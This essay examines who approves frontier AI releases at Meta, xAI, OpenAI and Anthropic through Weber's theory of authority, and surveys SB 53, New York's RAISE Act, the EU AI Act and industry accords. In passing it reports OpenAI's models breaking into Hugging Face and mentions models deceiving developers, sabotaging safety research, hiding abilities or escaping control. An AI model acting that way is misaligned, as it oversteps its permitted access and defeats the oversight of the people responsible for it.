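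The framework covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A model reaches the High threshold if releasing it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe in one of these areas. It reaches Critical if further development alone could do so, or if its release would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot reduce the risk in the planned setting. Meta may release a High or Critical model only once safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". This standard is fairly demanding, but the same two officials assign the threshold and judge the remaining risk. For Critical models, Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

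Meta published this version of the framework on 8 April 2026, the day it launched Muse Spark, the first of its Muse models. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the framework and the model's safety report together. Staff may well have settled the criteria months earlier, but outsiders saw them only when they learned that the model had passed, so they cannot check whether the results influenced the criteria.

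In August, Zuckerberg promised more supervision. Sources, a technology newsletter, reports that a new independent committee of Meta's board will approve the criteria for releasing models and audit whether releases comply. This would stop Wang's team from setting its own standard, and directors with access to the test results could find breaches that outsiders would miss. But an audit may come after a launch, and the committee's announced powers do not include a veto over a particular model. Its members are independent in that they do not work for Zuckerberg, but his votes elect them.

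### Who approves a release at xAI

xAI has published several versions of its framework, and the current one does not say who decides. The first, a draft from February 2025, was meant for models "not currently in development", and xAI (2025) promised an update within three months. The update is dated 20 August, six months later. In between, in July, the company launched Grok 4, which had been in training since about September 2024. The draft therefore did not apply to the most important model xAI released that year.

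In its December 2025 framework, xAI (2025) set two numerical criteria for release, which were more precise than most of those at OpenAI or Anthropic. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 forbidden questions about biology and chemistry, and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models stay honest under pressure. The second limit was lenient, but anyone with the results could have checked whether a model met both. xAI also reserved the right to decide that the benefits of a release outweighed a risk that a test had identified.

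The version that took effect on 30 June 2026 omits both numbers. xAI (2026) now promises to proceed only if it finds a model's risks "acceptable", and describes the final decision as "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". It names no person or committee to make that judgement, and its governance section is two sentences long.

The new version is stricter in some respects. xAI dropped the passage about benefits outweighing risks, added the manipulation of users to the dangers it assesses, and required evaluation before public release. But the framework does not settle who makes the decision, whereas Schauer's police officer who must "ensure safe driving" at least knows that the decision is hers. Nothing in the framework would stop Musk from deciding himself, or from leaving the decision to an engineer and reversing it the next day.

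### Zuckerberg and open weights

Zuckerberg's stated views on publishing model weights have changed. In 2024 he wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later, Fortune (2025) reported that he had become more cautious and had warned that AI could become a force for replacing large parts of society.

Meta kept Muse Spark proprietary when it released the model in April 2026, unlike its earlier Llama models. This is the clearest restriction on a Meta release in this period, but there is little sign that safety was the reason. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta hoped to open later versions, and that an unnamed executive admitted the model trailed its rivals in some abilities. A company in that position has a commercial reason to keep its methods to itself. It is also unclear whether Zuckerberg made the decision personally, although Meta would hardly have changed a policy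 he had championed in public if he had objected.

In August Zuckerberg partly reversed course. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to do the same for a version of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he says he is "more worried about centralization" than about the specific risks others discuss. On this view, putting AI in everybody's hands is itself a check on power. Fortune (2026) adds a competitive motive, since Chinese open models had come uncomfortably close to the best American ones.

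Mark Zuckerberg has warned against concentrated control while holding 61 per cent of the votes at Meta. Publishing a model's weights does give up power over it, but he takes this irreversible step on everyone's behalf. Meta's framework treats open release as one of several ways to deploy a model and does not require or forbid it in general, so the company's changes of direction since 2024 did not require a change to its rules.

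Zuckerberg also opposes delay on principle. He wrote in August that any policy slowing American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models race ahead. Two months later, Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (2026) presented the company's most capable models so far, while OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for a slower pace. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, saw this as ending any hope of a slowdown, since coordination fails if one party does not comply. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that on launch day Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights.

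His wishes can also lead to safeguards. In the August essay, he wrote that people should have a fully private mode for their AI agents that even Meta could not look into. The Muse agent that Meta launched in September had more privacy options than Meta's earlier AI products, and a separate system called Sentinel that allows or blocks the agent's actions or asks the user to approve them. But Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta launched Muse without the fully private mode, which was not ready, and aimed to release it by the end of the year.

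### Grok after public incidents

Musk presented Grok 4 at a live launch in July 2025, about a day after Grok had praised Hitler in posts on X. xAI deleted posts but apologised only three days after the launch. The posts came from an earlier version, so they were not a test result for Grok 4, but they were a reason to re-examine how the company checked its changes. Musk evidently did not think this required a postponement.

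Users had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including minors. In January 2026, while regulators in several countries were investigating, X announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The change followed heavy outside pressure and applied to a product already in public use, so it is weak evidence that xAI had an effective rule of its own.

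SpaceX later had to disclose to investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes increase its legal, regulatory and reputational risk, according to Particle.news' *SpaceX Tells Investors Grok’s Loose Guardrails Create Legal Risk*. It had set aside roughly $530 million for probable losses in lawsuits, partly over sexualised images made without consent. SpaceX therefore knew that the modes it offered were risky, but this does not establish that Musk chose them himself. There is less evidence about Musk's part in particular decisions than about the part played by Zuckerberg, who writes long essays about his decisions.

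### An outside panel's grades

In July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, published the latest independent comparison of AI companies, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they thought best. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

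| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Governance and accountability | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C- | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | F |

The reviewers criticised Meta for giving its board no power over deployment decisions. They assessed the version of xAI's framework that still had numerical thresholds, and found no defined decision-maker and no body to advise or audit one, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

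These grades measure disclosure as well as safety. The institute admits that it often cannot tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it must assume official reports are truthful. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, so xAI lost some credit for not responding this time. The evidence also predates Zuckerberg's new committee, Muse Wonder and xAI's June framework. Still, the gap between 2.66 and 0.65 is too large for the missing survey response to explain.

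Some differences are visible without anyone's grades.

| | Meta | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Promised for each frontier release; Muse Spark's announced with the model | Current framework promises to document results, not to publish them | Published for GPT-6 Astra and revised six days after release | Published for each major model, with wider Risk Reports every three to six months |
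| Outside testing | More than before, according to the institute | Outside cyber tests by December 2025 | Broad, though some finished only after wide internal use | Some outside testers, but no independent audit of its evaluations |
| Reasons for release policy | Zuckerberg's public essays | A general standard of acceptable risk | System cards and statements by executives | System cards, Risk Reports and a log of policy changes |
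| Notable reversal | Closed Muse Spark, then promised to open a later version | Dropped both numerical criteria in June 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before launch | Dropped its commitment to pause |

OpenAI and Anthropic reverse themselves too. They usually leave more material behind with which to criticise the reversal.

### Founder control, culture or strategy

Anthropic has the highest score, even though its seven founders can also outvote everyone else when they agree. This counts against the view that founder control makes companies careless. Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The more relevant difference may be that Zuckerberg and Musk can each decide alone, while four of Anthropic's founders have to agree.

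Changes over time support the same conclusion. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Because each had the same dominant founder throughout, founder control cannot explain why one company improved and the other got worse. It could explain why both moved so far, since a founder who needs nobody's agreement can change policy quickly in either direction. Two companies over half a year are not enough to establish that, and the mergers around xAI may have disrupted its safety work regardless of who was in charge.

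Some failings have nothing to do with a single founder. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Strategy also affects release decisions. Meta was trying to catch up in 2026, and a company whose models trail the leaders has more reason to hurry and can argue that its releases add little danger. Open weights also suit a business that earns money from advertising better than one that sells access to its models. Meta's culture is harder to separate from its founder, who has had years to choose the senior staff. The reviewers marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, but a company with no founder in charge could do the same.

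Voting control affects what happens after someone objects to a release. An OpenAI executive who thinks Altman is about to release a dangerous model can go to a committee with the power to halt the release. Anthropic's trustees can elect new directors. At Meta and SpaceX, every internal appeal eventually reaches the founder or someone he can replace.

### Does sultanism fit?

Parts of Weber's account of the sultan, who treats his office and staff as his own, seem to fit these companies. Musk moved X into xAI and xAI into SpaceX, as a patrimonial ruler might rearrange his estates. Zuckerberg, in the 2025 memo creating his superintelligence laboratory, which invest24 reproduces, wrote that Meta's structure "allows us to move with vastly greater conviction and boldness". xAI's framework does not assign the release decision to any office, and Weber thought that defined offices distinguished a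 bureaucracy from a ruler's household.

The label comes from states, whose subjects cannot freely leave, and this is the usual objection to applying it to a company. Meta's researchers can resign, and Fortune wrote when Wang took over that many of its AI scientists already had. Weber would not have found this decisive, since in his account an employer has authority even over a worker who is free to quit. But the freedom to quit does weaken the founder's position, because good AI researchers have more alternative employers than a sultan's soldiers did, and a founder who loses enough researchers will have no model to release.

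A more serious problem is that a sultan's claim to obedience rests on tradition, while these founders' claim rests on share classes that investors accepted when they bought the stock, and perhaps on some charisma among employees. "Sultanism" therefore describes the extent of Musk's discretion over a Grok release and, to a lesser extent, Zuckerberg's over Muse, but it gives the wrong reason for people's obedience.

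Investors and customers also loosely limit that discretion. Shareholders cannot outvote either man, but they can sell, which makes it more expensive for him to raise money or pay staff in shares. Business customers can avoid a chatbot with an "Unhinged" mode, and Particle.news mentions Grok's weak adoption by companies. But Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic had contracted to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power, so its AI business can earn a great deal even if few companies trust Grok.

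None of this helps people who have no dealings with the company. In July 2026 Meta let users apply AI edits to photographs that other people had posted publicly on Instagram, without asking those people's permission, and Fortune (2026) reported an outcry. A woman whose picture a stranger alters with Grok may never have used Grok herself. She has no shares to sell and no job to resign from, and she never agreed to obey anyone at SpaceX. In Weber's terms, Musk has power over her but no authority, and she will probably need a court or a regulator if she wants to resist that power.

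## Laws, agreements and auditors that enforce a lab's own rules

People with no vote, job or contract at an AI company have to rely on courts and regulators. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest AI companies for breaking their own safety frameworks. Weber's distinction between convention and law in *Economy and Society* helps explain this change. Someone who breaks a convention meets with disapproval, while a rule is law if some people have the job of enforcing it and will probably use coercion against anyone who breaks it.

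Safety frameworks used to be closer to conventions than to laws. If OpenAI had ignored its own framework, journalists would have criticised the company and some employees might have resigned, but no official was responsible for punishing the breach.

Weber also calls an organisation autonomous if its own members make its rules, and heteronomous if outsiders impose them. American state laws mostly leave AI companies autonomous. Each company writes its own framework, and a state attorney general can sue if the company doesn't follow it. This enforcement moves the company towards legal-rational authority, in which rules also bind the person giving orders. How far it moves depends on how easily the leader can rewrite the rules and on the penalty for breaking them.

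### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies most fully to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, and reviews those thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. With every new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

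The company must also "comply with" its framework. But the legislature set no thresholds of its own, so a vague commitment remains vague even though it is enforceable. The company may also amend its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Read literally, this rule would let a chief executive who controls amendments loosen a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change almost a month later.

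California has no regular means of checking whether companies comply. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. They also send the office confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months, but nobody has to audit the reports or the summaries. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, objects that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

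The law makes whistleblowing safer for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. A company may not retaliate against them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger, to the Attorney General. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Weber thought staff are most loyal when their income depends on the ruler, and this protection makes these employees' income depend a little less on whoever runs the company. The protection does not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

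Only the Attorney General can sue for breach of a framework, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly's analysis. For the smallest company with these duties, $1 million is about 17 hours' revenue. In Lohmann's terms, the fine is the loss a leader incurs by setting the rule aside, and it is far too small to deter a launch worth $50 million a week. A lawsuit could still hurt more than the fine, because it might reveal internal emails and minutes showing what the chief executive wanted.

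### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

A dispute over compliance arose within weeks. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, and Sam Altman said it was the company's first to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that its framework required at that level. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

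OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High hacking skills with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report published with the model. OpenAI's tests and experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy. But the company acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on proxies.

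OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the model can take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This shows how much depended on where OpenAI set its threshold for autonomy. It doesn't prove that the model had crossed that threshold, since a model can work for a long time under supervision. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that had sponsored SB 53, thought the framework was not ambiguous at all.

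Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that OpenAI was holding back full developer access, which would have let developers automate the model at scale, and was limiting sensitive security uses to vetted professionals. These precautions mainly protect against misuse by people, whereas the complaint was about a model that misbehaves by itself.

If the Midas Project read the framework correctly, a rule forbade a release that OpenAI's leaders wanted, and the company went ahead on its own interpretation of the rule. The other release decisions did not quite provide such a test. If OpenAI was right, the rule permitted the release and the case shows little. Under SB 53, a court can now decide which reading is correct. The law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to follow a framework, so ambiguity might not be a complete defence.

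The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed.

Enforcement can also discourage companies from promising much. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that SB 53 lets a company "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and change it as needed. Precise commitments give the Attorney General more to enforce than vague ones, so any company lawyer would now have a reason to recommend vaguer wording. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and xAI removed its numerical criteria in June. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and xAI may also have had other reasons.

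### The break-in that the law did not cover

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A model's deception of its developer to escape control can also count, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators had narrowed some categories to incidents that actually result in harm.

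State officials investigated anyway. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena in August. California opened a formal investigation the same month and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general with broad powers to demand documents may learn more about a company's decisions than an office that waits for incident reports. But these investigations began after the break-in became public, and a subpoena does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

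Under California's approach, companies design their own precautions and the government checks their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends this as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which detailed rules would work. It accepts that California still needs better evaluators and fuller information about serious incidents. Two people who worked on the study have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined the office that receives California's incident reports.

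### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as a bill in January, copies California's duty to "comply with" a published framework. It also has the same size thresholds and the same 30 days to publish amendments. New York is stricter about incidents, requiring a company to report one within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred.

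The larger difference is that New York has a regulator for the law. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can issue regulations, including further reporting requirements, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. Large developers must register with the office, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more. The office would then know who has a large financial stake, but not necessarily who controls the votes.

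Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (Public.Law), New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a lab's first violation, such as failing to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later one. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

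StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that a proposed second version of the act would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing power companies use. An auditor who answers only to the company mostly risks losing a client by objecting, but a licensed auditor could also lose their license for approving bad work.

Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

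### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union leaves companies less autonomy. Its AI Act places special duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The companies must evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write a framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, and release a model only if its risks meet that standard. The company must also send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model and normally use independent outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused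 to sign, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

Signatories still propose their own level of acceptable risk, but the Commission can examine a model itself and disagree. It can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a company that refuses, but it can remove a model only from the European market. No American state law described here gives an official comparable powers.

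Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $600 million, which is 600 times the Californian penalty for one violation and too large for a chief executive to treat as an ordinary cost of launching early.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
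| What must the company publish? | Its framework, and a risk summary with each new model | The same | Less; the fullest reports go to the AI Office |
| What must it follow? | Its own framework | Its own framework | The Act's duties, which it can meet through the code |
| Who checks? | The Attorney General, relying largely on reports and whistleblowers | A new state office and the attorney general | The AI Office, with power to evaluate models |
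| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and possible withdrawal |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 |

### Federal pre-emption

Congress could undo much of the American part of this table by passing a law that overrides (pre-empts) state laws. SB 53 expressly yields to any such federal law. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policies, describes a White House proposal to override state AI laws without creating a new regulator. It was still a proposal in July 2026. In November, New York was setting up its enforcement and California was still working out how to apply its law.

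If Congress removed the state duties without replacing them, a company's framework would again be little more than a convention in the United States. European duties would continue, but they do not require a company to follow its framework when it releases a model only to Americans.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far preferred agreements. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

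The accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire outside auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They must set minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim to hold" a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on time and still launch several models before receiving a report.

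The deadlines also do not require any release to wait for an auditor's approval. The company hires the auditor and could presumably choose another next year, which gives the auditor a reason to soften its criticism. An independent director on a SpaceX board committee would still owe the seat to Elon Musk's votes. The audits could still be useful, especially at xAI, whose framework does not name anyone to make the release decision, because an auditor would at least have to ask who made it.

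A company that ignores the accord faces no set penalty. In Weber's terms the accord is a convention, a rule enforced by disapproval, though a president's disapproval probably worries a chief executive more than a journalist's does. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

California's law could already make parts of the accord enforceable. If a company wrote into its framework that an outside auditor must review every major release, it would have to comply or amend the framework and justify the change. Even without that clause, a company that falsely announced an audit of its catastrophic risks might break the ban on misleading statements. Companies can avoid the first, stronger duty by keeping the accord out of their frameworks.

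### The companies' own standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Weber counted the rules of any association as law, not only those of a state, if it had people ready to enforce them. A private body with inspectors and real sanctions could therefore bind its members. It could also write technical standards faster than a legislature, and with better access to people who understand the models. But its founders would be writing their own rules, and a member that disliked a decision might leave. Expulsion or resignation would have to harm a company, for instance because insurers or large customers insisted on membership.

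Competition law may restrict what such a body can do. Rivals who privately agree to delay their products can look like a cartel, even if they do it for safety. A government-imposed limit would avoid most of this problem and also cover companies that declined to join.

### Would a rule for one company survive competition?

In late 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for limits on the whole industry. OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in November. Amodei wants state and federal "speed limits" on building and deploying the most advanced models so that safety work can keep up, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Recommend Structured Constraints On Frontier AI Models* (Faridi, 2026). CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that California's Attorney General and a state senator have introduced a bill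 to this effect.

These proposals rest on the argument that a company will stop following a rule that binds only itself when its rivals are free to go ahead. Suppose two companies each have a model that failed its safety tests.

| | Rival holds back | Rival releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 4 |
| Company releases | 14 | 6 |

The numbers are invented and show what each outcome is worth to the company. Releasing earns it 4 more than waiting if its rival waits, and 2 more if its rival releases. Both therefore release and get 6 each, although each would get 10 if both waited. If a law imposes an expected penalty of more than 4 on any company that releases, both will wait. If the authorities catch only half of violations, the fine itself must be more than 8 for the expected penalty to exceed 4.

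If only one company has such a rule, its rival releases and the company is left with 4 when it could have had 6. Its leaders then have a reason to reinterpret or amend the rule, and SB 53 doesn't stop them, because it enforces whatever framework the company has at the time. Enforcing each company's own promises makes them harder to break quietly, but it doesn't solve the problem Amodei describes, because companies can still compete by promising less.

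The argument depends on the numbers, though. If customers would abandon a company that released a failed model, releasing alone might be worth 8 instead of 14. The company would then do better to hold back as long as its rival did too. It seems plausible that customers would leave over a model that misuses their files, which may be partly why OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for anyone else. It is much less plausible that they would leave over a model that helps a terrorist make a weapon, because most of the victims would not be customers. A rule for one company is therefore most likely to fail when the people in danger are not its customers.

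The record fits this fairly well. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview despite competition, but neither decision required the company to stay behind its competitors for long. The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped could have required that.

A less generous reading is that leading companies can recommend a speed limit at little risk to themselves, because one that slowed everyone equally would preserve their lead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company has been catching up, opposes any such limit. Calling for a law also does not restrict them until a legislature passes it, and in the meantime the lack of one gives them a convenient reason to carry on.

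Anthropic and OpenAI could answer this suspicion by committing now to a pause that takes effect once named competitors accept the same terms. Neither would risk falling behind those competitors by signing first. Each would need a way to check that the others were complying, including during training and internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Inspectors with access to every signatory could do this. It would be harder if each company hired its own auditor, unless the companies let their auditors share what they find.

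## Whether fixed rules do better than personal judgement

California can now fine an AI company for departing from its own safety framework. This protects the public only if the framework leads to better release decisions than a capable leader would make without it. Weber can be quoted in support of both rules and personal judgement, since he thought rules made modern administration reliable but feared a society run by people who only follow them.

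### Formal law and Kadi-justice

In *Bureaucracy*, Weber contrasts formal law, in which a trained judge applies general concepts to each case, with what he calls Kadi-justice. A kadi (Schauer spells it "cadi") is a judge in an Islamic court. Weber uses the word for anyone who decides each case informally, by ethical or practical values, and he writes that such justice "knows no reasoned judgment whatever". He found something close to it in German juries, which gave verdicts without stating reasons, and in much of English justice.

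The name "Kadi-justice" is unfair to real kadis, since Weber admits that the historical kadi was bound by sacred tradition and often interpreted it very formalistically. Samour (2022), in *Judicial Bureaucracy*, writes that Weber was surely wrong about Kadi-justice but still finds his work useful for studying how Islamic judges became professionals. The term is best used only for an ideal type that has little to do with Islam.

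Weber accepted that administration needs room for "creative" discretion, and reported the common view that general norms should serve mainly as barriers around it. This discretion differs from a patrimonial ruler's favour because "rationally debatable 'reasons'" stand behind every official act. The official either applies a norm or weighs ends against means. A chief executive who announces that a model feels ready is therefore acting like Weber's kadi, while one who weighs its benefits and dangers in a document that colleagues can dispute is acting rather like an official, even if no threshold applies.

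Formal rules may also leave more to personal judgement than Weber believed. Kennedy (2004), in *The Disenchantment of Logically Formal Legal Rationality*, argues that Weber's view of legal formalism conflicts with the "decisionist" side of his own thought, roughly the idea that reasoning cannot settle every question and somebody has to choose. Weber did not apply this idea to formal legal reasoning, but Kennedy does. It also applies to safety frameworks. An expert who decides whether a model gives "significant" help to a weapon-maker is making a choice that the framework's wording leaves open.

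### The case for leaving it to a person

In *Parliament and Government in Germany*, written during the First World War, Weber describes bureaucracy as a living machine that was helping to build "the housing of that future serfdom". He worried partly about freedom and partly about the kind of person who ends up in charge. In his view, an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but if his superior insists, honour requires him to carry it out as if he believed in it. Weber thought a political leader who behaved like this would deserve contempt. A leader has to be able to threaten resignation and must take personal responsibility for a cause.

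Weber extended the point to business. He thought a man who runs a company in the spirit of an official, working dutifully through regulations and orders, is "useless" to the company, however able he is. He blamed Germany's political failures since Bismarck's resignation on government by such men.

A company's officials could all do their jobs properly and still release a dangerous model, because it had passed every test in the framework and nobody had asked whether releasing it was a good idea. A framework can cover only the dangers its writers have thought of. Anthropic's policy had no threshold for the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview, so the company's leaders had to use their own judgement to restrict it.

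This is a good argument for letting a leader be stricter than the rules, but not for letting him be laxer. The harder case is when the framework forbids a release and the leader thinks the framework is wrong.

A leader who overrules a failed test will sometimes be right, because tests can be wrong. Suppose a test passes 20 per cent of unsafe models and fails 10 per cent of safe ones, and that 100 models in every 1,000 are unsafe. The test then fails 80 unsafe models and 90 safe ones, so a rule against releasing any failed model blocks more safe models than unsafe ones. A leader who reviews those 170 failures and judges correctly 80 per cent of the time will release 72 safe models and 16 unsafe ones. This is better than following the rule as long as an unsafe release does less than 4.5 times as much harm as a safe one does good.

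If the leader badly wants to launch and finds an excuse to release nine in ten failed models, whether or not they are safe, he releases 81 safe models and 72 unsafe ones. The case for discretion therefore depends on how well a leader judges when he has a strong interest in the outcome, and outsiders have almost no way of measuring that. He will often have little evidence besides the test results he proposes to disregard.

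Defenders of personal judgement can also point to Weber's complaint that committees are slow and make it unclear who is responsible. But speed matters most when a company needs to withdraw a model or pause its training, and it could get that speed by letting any one of several people stop a model alone. It has less need for someone who can launch a model quickly, except in the unusual case where people defending against a threat urgently need it.

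The argument from responsibility fits founders badly. Weber's leader can threaten to resign because he answers to a monarch or the people, but a founder who holds most of the votes has nobody to whom he could make that threat. Weber also looked to parliament, rather than an unchecked ruler, to control officials. He warned that a monarch who tries to govern personally is usually deceived. The monarch enjoys a "romantic semblance of power" while his officials exercise the real power behind him without having to answer for it. A founder who insists on deciding every release from a two-page summary may be in much the same position.

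Weber had a reason for trusting businessmen's knowledge more than that of kings. In another translation of his essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Theoretical Genealogies*, the first part of an anthology on the state, he observes that an official who gets a statistic wrong suffers no direct economic loss, whereas a firm loses money when it miscalculates and may not survive. This is a sensible reason to trust a founder's judgement about prices or customers, but a much weaker one to trust his judgement about a danger that would mostly affect people who have never dealt with the company.

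### The case for rules

Weber thought modern capitalism needed predictable courts and officials, because a firm that has bought expensive machinery cannot plan if it cannot predict how a judge will rule. In *Bureaucracy* he gives the example of Tunisia, where for a generation after the French occupation a religious court settled land disputes by "free discretion", which frustrated investors. An AI company's customers have a similar interest in knowing what would make it withdraw a model.

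England does not fit this argument well, as Weber recognised. It was the first highly developed capitalist country, yet its law relied on precedent and its courts were less bureaucratic than Germany's. He explained this partly by arguing that English procedure largely denied justice to the economically weak, which did not harm capitalists. Discretion can be predictable for people with influence. Members of the public need a published threshold for release, even if a large customer who can telephone the chief executive does not.

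Rules also give objectors a standard to cite. An employee needs less courage to say that a model failed a written requirement than to say that the chief executive has misjudged it. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for not meeting a standard it had never published, outsiders could not check the decision or hold the company to the same standard next time. A leader can provide some of these benefits without a rule by writing down his reasons. But a rule is written before the decision, whereas capable staff can write good reasons for almost any decision once they know what it is.

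A rule may outlast the person who made it. Bismarck had made his ministers completely dependent on him, and after he resigned he was surprised to see them carry on as if one official had simply replaced another. Weber writes, in the translation in *Theoretical Genealogies*, that even an occupying army can keep a country's bureaucracy running by changing the people at the top. When a cautious founder leaves, the company loses his judgement but can keep his release thresholds and the staff trained to apply them. But Bismarck's bureaucracy worked just as smoothly for people he disliked, so a careless successor who can amend the thresholds will inherit an efficient staff to apply the new ones.

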